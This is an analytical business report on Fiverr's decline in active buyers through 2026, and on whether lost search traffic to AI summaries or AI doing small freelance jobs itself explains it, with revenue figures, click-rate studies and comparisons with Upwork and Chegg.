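# Fiverr's turn to AI agents as search sends it fewer buyers

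## What Fiverr is and what it announced in October 2026

Fiverr International is an Israeli company that runs an online marketplace where businesses buy services from freelancers, such as logo design, translation, video editing, coding and business plans. Micha Kaufman, a founder, is its chief executive. The company's shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, and its 2025 revenue was $430.9 million.

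Freelancers on Fiverr sell gigs, which are services with a fixed scope and a stated price and delivery time. They write their offers first, and customers pick from a catalogue, much as in an online shop. Elsewhere, customers often have to describe the job, wait for bids and choose among the bidders. Many gigs are small, and the company's name refers to the five-dollar jobs it started with.

On 29 October 2026, with its third-quarter results, Fiverr told investors that its customers were moving from web search to AI assistants, conversational products such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions and can use outside services. It was therefore rebuilding its systems so that AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, could find and hire its freelancers.

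By then Fiverr had lost about a quarter of its buyers within a year. Kaufman blames search, which used to bring customers to the site for free. A less comfortable explanation is that AI now does much of the small work those customers used to buy. A new channel could bring buyers back if search is the cause, but if AI has replaced the work itself, fewer people would need Fiverr however they reached it, and the company would have to rely on larger projects and its other products.

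### One order, from listing to payout

A freelancer on Fiverr called Mcrebo offers to edit a manuscript for $30, with delivery within four days and an additional revision. The gig listing is headlined *I will edit your book or story* and is in the proofreading and editing category. It shows the task, price and deadline, so a buyer can order immediately without contacting Mcrebo first.

The buyer pays when placing the order, and Fiverr holds the money while Mcrebo works. Mcrebo sends back the edited text, and the buyer accepts it or asks for the revision. Once the order is complete, Fiverr keeps its share and credits the rest to Mcrebo's account, from which Mcrebo can withdraw it through a payment firm that Fiverr works with. At the end of 2025, Fiverr held $159.8 million of user funds and owed users $149.5 million on their accounts, according to the balance sheet in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder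 Letter*, published in February 2026.

This arrangement makes a $30 deal between strangers practical, because a contract or an hour of haggling would cost more than the job. The fixed package removes the need to haggle. Fiverr holds the payment, so neither party has to worry that the freelancer will vanish with the money or that the buyer will refuse to pay.

Some freelancers have built firms on such orders. The founders of Mikel Consulting, a Canadian business that Fiverr presents to its shareholders as a success, joined in 2018 with business plans for as little as $5 and earned $16 in their first month. They have since earned more than $1 million from over 2,500 orders, or very roughly $400 an order. Fiverr would like many more sellers and buyers to follow that path as part of its upmarket shift, a move from small, quick gigs towards projects worth $1,000 or more. Such projects made up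 only 16% of the value of completed orders in the twelve months to September 2026, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026).

### The measures

Most of the argument about Fiverr turns on four numbers. They fit together in a simple way, and Fiverr defines each of them exactly.

Gross merchandise value, or GMV, is the total value of what buyers order on the marketplace before Fiverr takes its share. It excludes value added tax and similar taxes, as well as chargebacks and refunds. An active buyer is a customer who has ordered at least one gig in the past twelve months, even if the order was later canceled. Spend per buyer is GMV over the past twelve months divided by the number of active buyers. The take rate is the share of GMV that Fiverr keeps as marketplace revenue.

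It follows that, over any twelve months,

marketplace revenue = active buyers × spend per buyer × take rate.

In 2025 Fiverr had 3.135 million active buyers, who spent an average of $342 each, for a gross merchandise value (GMV) of about $1.07 billion. Fiverr kept 27.7% of that, or about $297 million, which matches its reported marketplace revenue of $297.5 million to within rounding. It therefore earned about $95 per buyer that year.

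The active buyer count covers twelve months, so it reacts slowly. A customer who ordered in August 2025 and never came back stays in the count until August 2026. A sudden drop in new customers therefore takes a full year to show fully in the count, whereas quarterly revenue reflects the missing orders at once. Spend per buyer is an average, so it rises when small customers drop out, even if nobody spends more. Fiverr told shareholders in February that it would keep reporting both numbers but that they might become less indicative of its progress as it moved towards larger work. That may well be true, but Fiverr also has a reason to play down the buyer count while it is falling.

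Fiverr reports its revenue in two lines. Marketplace revenue is its share of freelance orders. Services revenue comes from other products, chiefly Fiverr Ads, which freelancers use to promote their gigs for a fee; Seller Plus, a paid programme for freelancers; and AutoDS, software tools for people who run online shops. AutoDS customers don't have to hire freelancers, so services revenue can grow while the marketplace shrinks. In 2025, services revenue rose by $45 million and marketplace revenue fell by $5.6 million, so total revenue rose by $39.4 million, or 10.1%. Active buyers had already dropped by almost 14%, from 3.63 million a year earlier.

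This report also uses adjusted EBITDA, which is operating profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Fiverr's version also excludes share-based pay and one-off items such as the cost of layoffs. It was $91.6 million in 2025, or 21.3% of revenue.

### Why a marketplace of small purchases depends on free traffic

The acquisition funnel is the series of steps from a person's first search or question to a paid order, with some people lost at each step. In an invented example, 1,000 people see a link to a Fiverr page in their search results, 50 click on it and two place an order. If the link was an advertisement at $1 a click, Fiverr has paid $50 for two buyers, or $25 each. At its average take rate, Fiverr keeps about $8.30 of a $30 first order, so it loses money on both buyers unless they order again.

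If the same 50 people arrive by organic clicks, or visits from unpaid search results, the search engine charges nothing and the two orders are profitable from the first day, apart from the cost of handling them. The size of the purchase therefore matters a great deal. At the same take rate, a $5,000 project would bring Fiverr nearly $1,400, enough to pay for advertising and even some of a salesperson's time, while a $30 editing job would bring in too little to cover those costs.

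The catalogue also suits search engines. Each gig has its own page, with a title that names a task in the words a customer might type. The Mcrebo gig also has a one-sentence description of the sort that search engines can display under a link, which mentions proofreading and editing, the book or story, the additional revision and the four days. Across the whole catalogue, Fiverr has a page for almost any small job a person could look for, and freelancers supply most of the text. Search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of shaping pages so that they rank high in unpaid results, is especially valuable for reaching people who need a freelancer once or twice a year. Somebody who hires every week may go straight to Fiverr, but a café owner who needs one menu translated is more likely to start with a search engine.

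Fiverr spent $176.7 million on sales and marketing in 2025, which was 41% of its revenue and about half of its operating expenses. It reported that in 2025 it took less than six months for revenue from new buyers to cover the marketing money spent on winning them. That calculation includes spending on SEO, so organic clicks cost Fiverr money even though search engines don't charge for them.

Unpaid traffic lowers the average cost of acquiring a buyer. If half of all new buyers arrive free and the other half cost $25 each, the average is $12.50. If half of the free buyers stop coming, the average rises to about $16.70, even though advertising prices have not changed. A company in that position can buy more clicks at a worse return or accept fewer buyers. In its February letter, Fiverr listed among its risks its dependence on traffic to its website and the possibility that AI would reduce demand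 for some of the services on offer.

### The announcement of 29 October 2026

On the call with investors, Kaufman said organic clicks were declining across the web and winning customers had become more expensive for every company that relies on conventional search. In his account, Fiverr's freelancers were as good as before, and the problem was how customers reached them. He called it "a funnel problem" and said funnels can be rebuilt. Management expects the pressure on traffic to last into 2027.

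The rebuilding has two parts. Fiverr has opened its catalogue to other companies' software, and customers can now reach it from inside Claude and ChatGPT. One route into the catalogue is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI assistants and agents use to call outside services. Fiverr has also launched Mira, an AI "headhunter" that turns a buyer's brief into a project plan and proposes a freelancer.

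The results Fiverr released with this news were worse than a year earlier, but better than it had led investors to expect. Edgeman reported the figures below from the call, except for the change in adjusted EBITDA, which is calculated from the $24.2 million Fiverr had reported for the third quarter of 2025.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $90.9 million | −15.8% |
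| Marketplace revenue | $55.4 million | −24.7% |
| Services revenue | $35.5 million | +3.4% |
| Active buyers (past twelve months) | 2.4 million | −25.8% |
| Spend per buyer (past twelve months) | $373 | +12.9% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $14.5 million | −40% |

Associated Press' *Fiverr* (2025), a short notice on the previous year's results, gives the $107.9 million used as the base for the first line. Fiverr's revenue fell by $17 million between the two quarters, as marketplace revenue fell by about $18 million and services revenue rose by a little over $1 million. Services now bring in 39% of the total. Kaufman gave adjusted EBITDA as $14.9 million, while Esti Levy-Dadon, the chief financial officer, gave it as $14.5 million. Either figure is about 16% of revenue, down from 22.4% a year before.

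Fiverr reported revenue of $90.9 million for the quarter, above the $80 million to $88 million it had told investors in July to expect. Kaufman credited the services business, especially AutoDS, and tight control of costs. A campaign that AutoDS started with a large e-commerce company in late August went better than Fiverr had planned. The extra revenue did not come from the marketplace, so it probably did not reassure anyone worried about the freelance business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fiverr drops 6.4% after a Q3 earnings beat* (2026) gives the share price that morning as $8.53.

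The two executives explained the loss of buyers slightly differently. Kaufman spoke of the funnel, while Levy-Dadon attributed the 25.8% fall to shrinkage in lower-value transactional work, as well as to pressure on traffic and demand from changes in search. The shrinkage in small jobs describes what happened more than it explains it, and it is compatible with either side of the dispute. People may have stopped ordering small jobs because they no longer come across Fiverr, or because they no longer need anyone to do them.

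### What "restructuring" means here

PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026), published the day of the results, opens by saying that Fiverr is "restructuring its digital architecture". The short summary accompanying the article says only that the company is restructuring. A reader who saw only the summary could easily take it for news of layoffs, because in company reports "restructuring" usually means dismissing staff or closing units and booking the expense as a separate charge.

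The longer phrase describes the change better, because Kaufman described new software on the call: public programming interfaces, command-line tools, MCP connections, and a new system for matching buyers with freelancers. People used to find a gig through a search engine and then a web page. An AI agent needs to query the catalogue directly and get back an answer it can act on, which Fiverr's site for human visitors does not provide by itself.

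Fiverr had carried out a restructuring in the ordinary financial sense a year earlier. In September 2025 it announced that it would lay off about 250 people, some 30% of its staff, to become an "AI-first" company. Its February letter calls this "our restructuring in September" and says the aim was a leaner, faster and more agile organisation. Fiverr booked restructuring costs of $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly two thirds of them in research and development. A small correction in the fourth quarter brought the year's total to $3.4 million, or about $14,000 for each person who left, which is cheap for layoffs. The savings came quickly, with research and development spending, excluding share-based pay and one-off items, falling from $19.4 million in the third quarter to $15.2 million in the fourth.

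The third-quarter cost figures show no clear sign of a second round of layoffs in October 2026, but they can't rule one out. Adjusted operating expenses were $62.2 million, down from $66.7 million a year before, and Levy-Dadon said that the largest savings came from research and development and from sales and marketing. Much of that drop would be expected without new layoffs, because the third quarter of 2025 still included most of the pay of the people who left that September. Their departure doesn't as easily explain the $3.1 million drop since the second quarter of 2026, which could have come from less advertising, unfilled posts or further departures. A new restructuring charge would not appear in these figures, because Fiverr excludes such charges from its adjusted expenses and adjusted EBITDA.

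### From the layoffs to the October forecast

When Fiverr (2025) reported its results that November, some weeks after the layoffs, it described the changes as preparation for a successful 2026, and said that investing in AI and larger projects would get the marketplace growing again. Its forecast on 18 February 2026 was more guarded. Fiverr expected revenue of $380–420 million for the year, 3% to 12% below the $430.9 million of 2025, when revenue had grown 10%. It expected adjusted EBITDA of $60–80 million, down from $91.6 million.

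Fiverr presented the expected decline as partly its own choice. Under a multi-year transformation plan, it would concentrate on high-value work and deliberately put less effort into getting more out of low-end transactions. The plan covered the matching of buyers and freelancers, the product, the ways of reaching customers and internal operations. In the letter, Fiverr attributed the marketplace's weakness in 2025 to low confidence among small and medium-sized businesses and muted demand for freelance hiring, not to web search. To win customers, it planned to rely less on traditional paid channels and expand into "AI-native distribution environments". Fiverr was thus already turning to AI agents eight months before the October announcement, though it gave a different justification.

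Fiverr also named three results by which shareholders could judge the plan within four to six quarters, or by early to mid-2027. High-value work should make up a materially larger share of GMV, valuable customers should come back more often, and at least one AI-native channel should contribute "meaningful GMV". Fiverr did not specify how much GMV would be meaningful.

Fiverr's second-quarter revenue was $97.8 million, slightly below the $99.7 million that analysts had expected (Edgeman, 2026, *Fiverr International (NYSE:FVRR) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Misses Expectations By $0.02 EPS*). On 29 July the company cut its revenue forecast for the year to $356–372 million, so that even the top of the new range was below the bottom of the old one. It expected third-quarter revenue of $80–88 million. At the midpoint, that would be a 14% drop from the second quarter, for a business that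 had grown by a tenth the year before.

The reasons had also changed. In a July letter to investors, Kaufman wrote that Fiverr's customers were adopting AI faster and that in recent weeks the company had begun to see a marked slowdown in overall demand and in traffic. חביב ולדהורן (2026) reported this in *אפקט ה-AI* ("The AI effect") for the Israeli business daily Globes, whose English edition gave a similar account in *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). By the end of October, the emphasis had moved to traffic.

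With the October results, Fiverr raised its forecast for the year. חביב ולדהורן (2026), in *עקפה את התחזיות והעלתה את התחזית השנתית; פייבר עולה בטרום*, reported that the company still expected both revenue and EBITDA to shrink in 2026, so the new revenue forecast was below the $430.9 million of 2025. Some increase was close to automatic because third-quarter revenue had come in $6.9 million above the midpoint of the July outlook. The AutoDS campaign, which had contributed most to that surplus, was also due to continue through the fourth quarter. The forecast could therefore rise without any improvement in the marketplace, where management expected the traffic problems to continue into 2027. In its February letter, the company had raised the prospect of faster growth that year.

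## The company's case: search stopped sending buyers

Kaufman argues that people still need logos and translated menus, but fewer of them get from a search engine to a page where they can order one. PYMNTS reports that he calls this a fundamental upheaval in internet search. On that view, Fiverr is one of many companies hurt by the change, and there is nothing wrong with what it sells.

In October he contrasted the funnel problem with "a talent problem", which would be harder to fix because Fiverr would have to replace its sellers and win back its reputation. He didn't address a third possibility, that customers have stopped wanting the work. Showing that the freelancers are as good as ever wouldn't rule that out, so his case depends on evidence about traffic.

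### Kaufman's account of Google

He gave the fullest version three months earlier, on 29 July. According to Fiverr's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how new AI models were weakening the business. Kaufman replied that the models mattered less than how other products were building them in, most noticeably Google's use of Gemini, its family of AI models, in Search. He said Fiverr's traffic had first come only from search, and later from AI assistants as well, but the two were now merging into a hybrid that sent fewer visitors. The Israeli technology news site CTech highlighted this remark in *Fiverr shares plunge as AI disruption forces a major outlook cut* (2026).

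Later in the call he described several effects that add to one another. Some people read Google's AI summary and never click a link, paid or unpaid. Ads already fill most of the results page, which leaves little room for unpaid links and makes SEO less effective. AI assistants show links, but people click them less often than search results. Finally, he said, fewer people were coming to Google, so Google was showing more ads, companies were competing harder for each placement, and each new customer cost more to acquire.

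The last step of the argument is the weakest. More advertising slots on a page would normally make each slot cheaper, and Google maintains that people are searching more. Prices could still rise because companies that lose free clicks all start bidding for paid ones at the same time. That would fit what Kaufman said in October about rising costs for every business that relies on conventional search.

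Fiverr's accounts are consistent with customers becoming more expensive to attract, but they don't prove it. Fiverr (2026) reports spending $38.6 million on sales and marketing in the second quarter of 2026, down from $41.8 million a year earlier, excluding share-based pay and one-off items. Marketplace revenue fell faster, so this spending rose from 56 to 61 cents per dollar of marketplace revenue. But weaker demand would also raise that ratio, and the spending covers other products as well as the marketplace. Levy-Dadon told analysts that Fiverr adjusts its marketing spending when traffic weakens, so some of the missing visitors may be people Fiverr chose not to pay to attract.

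The best evidence for Kaufman's view is the slowdown in large projects. If AI were only taking over small jobs, growth in projects worth $1,000 or more should have held up. In July, Levy-Dadon said that such projects in programming and in graphics had grown by more than 25% over the year. By October, Edgeman reported, growth in both categories had slowed to the mid-teens, and management blamed the disruption of SEO at the top of the funnel. A fall in traffic would reduce large and small orders alike, and Levy-Dadon had said in July that the slowdown affected the entire marketplace. She added that it hurt sales of Fiverr Ads and Seller Plus, since freelancers have less reason to pay for promotion when fewer buyers are looking. This pattern fits the company's explanation, though AI may also have begun to take over some larger work.

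When Kaufman says funnels can be rebuilt, he means that Fiverr can find other sources of customers. He isn't predicting that Google will send the old traffic back, since management expects the pressure to continue into 2027.

### How an answer on the results page removes a click

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and places above the ordinary search results. When a café owner searches for "how much does it cost to translate a menu", Google's systems first decide whether to show a summary. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google says it shows one when generative AI adds something to the usual results and it has high confidence in the quality of the answer. Google doesn't publish its thresholds or a list of the topics on which it withholds summaries.

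If the search qualifies for an AI Overview, a version of Gemini works with Google's ordinary ranking system and its database of facts. Unlike a chatbot answering from memory, it draws on web pages that the ranking system has found and combines their information into a few paragraphs, with links to some of the pages. A page can therefore supply part of the answer without receiving a visit. For example, a Fiverr guide to translation prices might contribute to the figure the café owner reads, even if the owner never opens the guide.

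The summary takes up the top of the screen and pushes the other links down. An owner who only wanted a price finds it there and stops looking. In the past, the same person would have opened two or three pages to find it, and one might have been a Fiverr page with a translator's offer and an order button. Many of a marketplace's visits from search come from people who were looking for information and discovered that they could buy.

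An owner who searches for "hire menu translator" still has to go elsewhere, because a search summary can't deliver a translated menu, although an AI assistant could do the translation itself. AI Overviews therefore probably reduce Fiverr's visits from people still finding out what they need more than its visits from people ready to hire. This makes the damage harder to measure, because people ready to hire are worth much more per visit.

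Google extended these features in several steps, each of which gave searchers another reason to stay on its pages. It launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, and a year later it offered them in more than 200 countries and territories. Also in May 2025, it opened AI Mode to all users in the United States. AI Mode replaces the list of links with a conversation in which Gemini answers the question and any follow-ups. That August, Google extended it to 180 more countries. In January 2026, it put a newer model, Gemini 3, behind AI Overviews and let people go straight from a summary into an AI Mode conversation.

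Kaufman didn't say which change he meant. He dated the sharp slowdown to the last weeks of June 2026, five months after the January update, so that update alone doesn't explain the timing well.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known figures come from a July 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It used the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary. They clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without a summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

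*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same 15% and 8%, but it probably draws on the same browsing records, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Its researchers counted a click when the next address a person visited matched a link on the first page of results. If it matched none of them, they recorded that the person had left Google for a different site. Someone who reads a summary, remembers Fiverr and types its address would fall into that last group, so the figures would show a search without a click even though Fiverr had a visitor.

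A bigger difficulty is that the searches with summaries differed from those without. In Pew's data, summaries appeared on 53% of searches of ten words or more but on only 8% of searches of one or two words. Long searches are often questions, and people who ask a question may click less than people looking for a particular website, whether or not there is a summary. The gap between 15% and 8% therefore mixes the effects of the summary and the kind of search.

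*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), who followed 1,000 users for two weeks and found that AI Overviews substantially reduced organic clicks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, evidently citing the same experiment, puts the reduction at 38%. Searches that ended without a click rose by 33%, and users were no more satisfied with their results. Because users were randomly assigned to see the summaries or not, differences between types of search can't explain the result. The 38% reduction is somewhat smaller than the 47% drop implied by Pew's two percentages, which suggests that Pew's comparison overstates the effect, but not by much.

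### From 1,000 searches to an order

These rates let us redo the invented example from the previous section, in which 50 visits led to two orders of $30. Suppose that 1,000 people search for something a Fiverr freelancer could do, and that Fiverr gets a third of all clicks on the results, which is generous but keeps the numbers simple. The order rate and Fiverr's share of about $8.30 an order stay the same.

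| | No AI answer | AI answer, Pew's click rate | AI answer, 38% fewer clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks on any result | 150 | 80 | 93 |
| Visits to Fiverr | 50 | 27 | 31 |
| Orders | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Fiverr's share | $16.60 | $8.90 | $10.30 |

At Pew's rate, Fiverr loses 23 visits and about one order. Buying those visits back at $1 a click would cost $23 and recover less than $8 of revenue, which explains Kaufman's complaint.

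The table describes searches that all produce an AI Overview, but in March 2025 fewer than one in five searches did. If 18% of the 1,000 searches had one, total clicks would fall from 150 to about 137, or by 8%. If half had one, clicks would fall to 115, or by 23%. So how badly AI Overviews hurt Fiverr depends heavily on how often they appear in searches related to hiring. Google doesn't publish its criteria for showing them, so outsiders can find out only by running the searches themselves.

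The example also assumes that the visitors who disappear would have ordered as often as those who remain. That is probably too pessimistic, because people who are satisfied with a price in a summary were, on average, less likely to order than people who read the summary and click anyway. Orders should then fall by less than visits, which somewhat weakens the search explanation.

### Traffic to whole websites

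Clicks on a results page are an indirect measure of what a company like Fiverr notices, the number of people who arrive at its site. Arrivals are unusually easy to track for Wikipedia because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes how many readers reach each article from search engines. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* uses those records to estimate how much traffic Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* gives a fall of about 15%. Many of the searches behind those visits never displayed a summary, so the loss among searches that did is probably larger.

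Commercial publishers report a fall in search traffic in line with the Wikipedia estimate. Digital Content Next, an American trade association for online publishers, surveyed 19 of its members and found that their median traffic from Google Search in May and June 2025 was 10% lower than a year earlier. The sample is small, the publishers have a grievance against Google, and the survey didn't isolate the effect of AI.

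These losses of 10% to 15% are too small to explain, on their own, why Fiverr's marketplace revenue fell by almost a quarter in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Wikipedia should be among the sites hit hardest, since a summary can repeat in full the sort of facts it supplies. If it lost about 15%, the changes to search would have to have hurt Fiverr considerably more to account for the whole decline. That is possible, because the publisher figures are from 2025 and Google has since gone further.

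Kaufman's account rests on more than AI Overviews, though. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* cites research by Padilla and colleagues, which found that people who take up a separate AI assistant use traditional search less and visit smaller websites less. A person who asks ChatGPT how to get a menu translated never reaches Google's results page, so the studies of click rates don't count that person. Including these people would make the loss of traffic larger. It would also make the loss harder to interpret, because the assistant can usually translate the menu itself.

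### Google's reply

Google denies that it is sending websites far fewer visitors. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote on the company's blog in August 2025 that total organic clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She added that the average click had become more valuable, because fewer people went straight back to the results after opening a page. Reid attributed reports of dramatic declines to flawed methods, isolated examples and losses that began before the AI features arrived. Google had already objected that the searches in Pew's study were not representative.

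Reid gave no click totals, so nobody outside Google can check the statement. It could still be true even if everything Pew and the experimenters found is right, because they measured clicks per search, while Reid was describing total clicks, which also depend on how many searches people make. If summaries appear on 18% of searches and Pew's two click rates hold, Google would need about 9% more searches to keep total clicks level. That much growth in a year is plausible. In May 2025 Google said that AI Overviews had raised usage by more than 10% in its largest markets for the kinds of search that show them.

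For those searches, however, the extra usage doesn't make up for the lost clicks. If people search 10% more but click 38% less, websites still get about a third fewer clicks from them. For total clicks to hold steady, other kinds of search have to grow. This becomes harder as summaries spread. If half of all searches had one, Google would need 30% more searches to make up the loss at Pew's rates.

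A stable total can also hide a shift from some websites to others. Reid wrote that some sites were losing traffic while forums, videos and personal accounts were gaining it. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* mentions a finding that AI Overviews increased engagement on Reddit, the discussion site, whereas Wikipedia saw a fall. Fiverr's catalogue of freelance services has little in common with a forum, so it would not be surprising if it were among the sites losing traffic. Google's statement, even if accurate, therefore does little to answer Kaufman. It also dates from August 2025, almost a year before the slump he was trying to explain.

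Google's claim that people search more than before, if it is true, contradicts his explanation that a shortage of people on Google is driving up the price of its advertisements.

### Other companies that blame search

Upwork, Fiverr's largest American competitor, gives a similar account. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors in November 2026 that traditional search "is being disrupted" as more people turn to AI assistants, and that Upwork had been changing how it finds customers (Upwork, 2026). Brown had also raised the subject the previous quarter, so both companies began to complain about search at about the same time. This makes it less likely that Fiverr lost search traffic through a mistake of its own, such as a redesign that lowered its pages in the rankings.

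The two companies' agreement doesn't show that search is the cause, because they would also lose customers together if AI were doing freelancers' work. Each also has a motive to prefer the explanation that makes its product look healthy. Brown also spoke of having managed "a challenging demand environment" earlier in the year, a broader complaint than one about search.

Upwork's revenue was $186 million in the third quarter, about 8% below the $201.7 million it reported a year earlier, while Fiverr's fell by almost 16%. An average Upwork client spends $5,418 a year, more than 14 times as much as an average Fiverr buyer. Companies that hire freelancers on that scale presumably have an account and go to the site directly, so a change at Google should affect them less. Upwork's smaller decline therefore fits Kaufman's explanation, but it also fits the other one, since a client who spends thousands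 is probably buying work that is harder for AI to do.

Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, is a more extreme case. Students used to find it by typing their questions into Google. In February 2025 it sued Google over AI Overviews and told investors that visits from non-subscribers in January were 49% lower than a year earlier. A Google spokesman responded to the lawsuit by saying that AI Overviews made Search more useful and sent visitors to a wider variety of sites. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, and blamed "the new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google.

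Chegg shows how quickly a business can shrink once search stops sending it customers, but it is less helpful for explaining the cause of Fiverr's trouble. In May 2023, a year before AI Overviews launched, Chegg had already warned that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. A student who wants the answer to a chemistry question gets Chegg's whole product from the summary at the top of the search page, so Chegg loses both the click and the student's need for its service. Fiverr can lose the click from someone who still needs the service. For example, an author can learn from a summary what proofreading costs and still need the manuscript proofread.

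### The figures Fiverr doesn't give

Fiverr has very likely lost some visitors to AI answers. The experiment shows that the summaries reduce clicks, Wikipedia's records show the effect on a whole site, and a company with a page for every small job is unlikely to have escaped it. It is unclear how much of Fiverr's decline this explains, and none of the outside studies covered Fiverr or any other freelance marketplace.

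Only Fiverr can fill that gap. Its regular measures don't show how customers arrive. Investors would need to know how many visits come from advertisements, AI assistants, people typing the address themselves and, most importantly, unpaid search. If half of all first orders began with a click from unpaid search, a 47% fall in those clicks would remove nearly a quarter of first orders, provided that the remaining visitors ordered as often as before. If only a fifth began that way, the same fall would remove about 9%, and something else would have to explain most of Fiverr's missing customers.

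On the July call, Matthew Condon of Citizens asked whether it was taking longer to recover marketing costs in every channel or only in search. The answer matters because if people who come from a TikTok campaign or an email are also ordering less, Google can hardly be the reason. Kaufman talked about Google's advertising prices and Fiverr's first advertisements on ChatGPT, but didn't say how the other channels were doing.

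On the same call, Bradley Erickson of RBC Capital Markets asked whether Google was making more people aware of AI tools or whether newer models could do more of the work. Kaufman first talked about Google and its summaries, then said the same was true of new tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In his opening remarks that morning, he had said more bluntly that "AI is automating simple tasks". Fiverr may have learned something between July and October that pointed towards search, but it has not published the traffic figures that would let others check.

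## The rival case: AI now does the work itself

Three months before Kaufman blamed the funnel, he gave investors another reason for Fiverr's losses. In Fiverr's results release of 29 July 2026, he said AI "absorbs high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks". If that is the main cause, ranking first in Google's results would not bring the orders back.

### Fiverr's explanation in July

In Fiverr's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), management gave AI as the first reason for the company's decline and traffic as the second. It attributed the 10% fall in revenue to a faster-than-expected decline in low-value work as customers adopted AI. It also thought that updates to large language models, the systems behind AI assistants, had contributed to the slowdown that began in the last weeks of June. By the end of June, Fiverr had 22% fewer active buyers than a year earlier. That count covers twelve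 months, so a few poor weeks can't explain the drop. On Fiverr's call with analysts, Levy-Dadon attributed it mainly to the loss of low-value work.

The losses were heaviest in work that AI does well. CTech named basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming as weak categories. Levy-Dadon said writing and translation had fallen furthest, by more than 24% over the twelve months to June, while most project sizes under $1,000 had lost at least 10% of their orders. A customer can get a product description, a simple logo or a short script from an AI assistant in a minute or two and decide immediately whether it is good enough.

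Kaufman didn't expect to win these orders back. "We are not competing for that work," he told investors. Later in the call he said Fiverr was removing freelancers whose low-end skills no longer attracted orders, because those freelancers took up space on the marketplace. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the only problem is how buyers reach the freelancers. But management had a motive for the July explanation too. Fiverr had been telling shareholders since February that it wanted to move away from small jobs, and losing those jobs looks better if no company could have kept them.

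### Why a $30 job is easy to lose

Ordering a $30 gig also takes time. The buyer has to compare sellers, explain what they want, wait a few days and perhaps ask for a revision. An AI assistant returns a draft at once, and a second draft costs little or nothing. Buyers therefore stop ordering once the freelancer's version, even if it is still better, isn't worth the extra $30 and the wait. On a $5,000 project, a mistake can cost far more than the fee, so the AI's work has to be much better before a buyer will accept it.

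Freelancers' own use of AI adds to Fiverr's problem. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), in *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* ("AI hits small freelance contracts"), reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr already use AI tools. A customer who suspects that a copywriter will type the request into ChatGPT has an obvious reason to use ChatGPT directly. Huxiu also reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was noticeably reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less.

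### The first months after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Freelance platforms gave economists an early view of its effects, because a client who needs less help can post fewer jobs without dismissing anyone. Job posts also fall when the economy slows, so researchers use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare work that a language model can do with work that it can't, on the same platform over the same months. A recession should hurt both, so a gap that opens between them after ChatGPT's release suggests that AI is the cause.

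Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied 1.4 million job posts on a major freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, posts for jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% relative to jobs that depend on manual skills, The Decoder reports. Posts fell by 30% in writing, 21% in software and web development, and 10% in engineering.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers instead of job posts, using the records of 92,547 people on Upwork to compare those in occupations exposed to ChatGPT with those in less exposed ones. TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay* reports a 2% drop in writing jobs and a 5.2% drop in monthly earnings in the first few months.

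Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall in the jobs clients requested, including those for which they never hired anyone, while Hui and colleagues found a 2% fall in the jobs each freelancer received. The number per freelancer can stay steady even when total work shrinks, if some freelancers leave and the rest share what remains. Fiverr earns a cut of every order, whoever carries it out, so the total number of jobs is a better guide to its position than the number per freelancer.

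The studies' dates matter more to the dispute over Fiverr than their exact percentages, because both cover months before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Those summaries therefore can't have caused the falls. A general loss of visitors also wouldn't easily explain why writing lost three times as large a share of its posts as engineering. AI was evidently taking freelance work before AI answers began to take clicks from search. These early results can't show how much of Fiverr's decline in 2026 has the same cause, because models have improved greatly since then and the public has become much more familiar with them.

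### Whether the effect has grown

Teutloff and colleagues (2025) sorted freelance jobs into narrow groups of skills and assessed whether a language model could replace each skill or would make it more useful. Demand for replaceable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50%, according to Stevens's summary in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026). Demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. The study's comparison also centres on the launch of ChatGPT, so it shows early gains and losses but not whether the losses later deepened.

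Stevens himself studied customers' spending, using data from his employer, Ramp, an American company that handles card and invoice payments for businesses. The data covered what thousands of firms spent on Upwork, Fiverr and five smaller marketplaces, and on OpenAI and Anthropic, from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Every firm in the sample had bought freelance work in both of the first two quarters of 2022. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that had used a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on any of them three years later.

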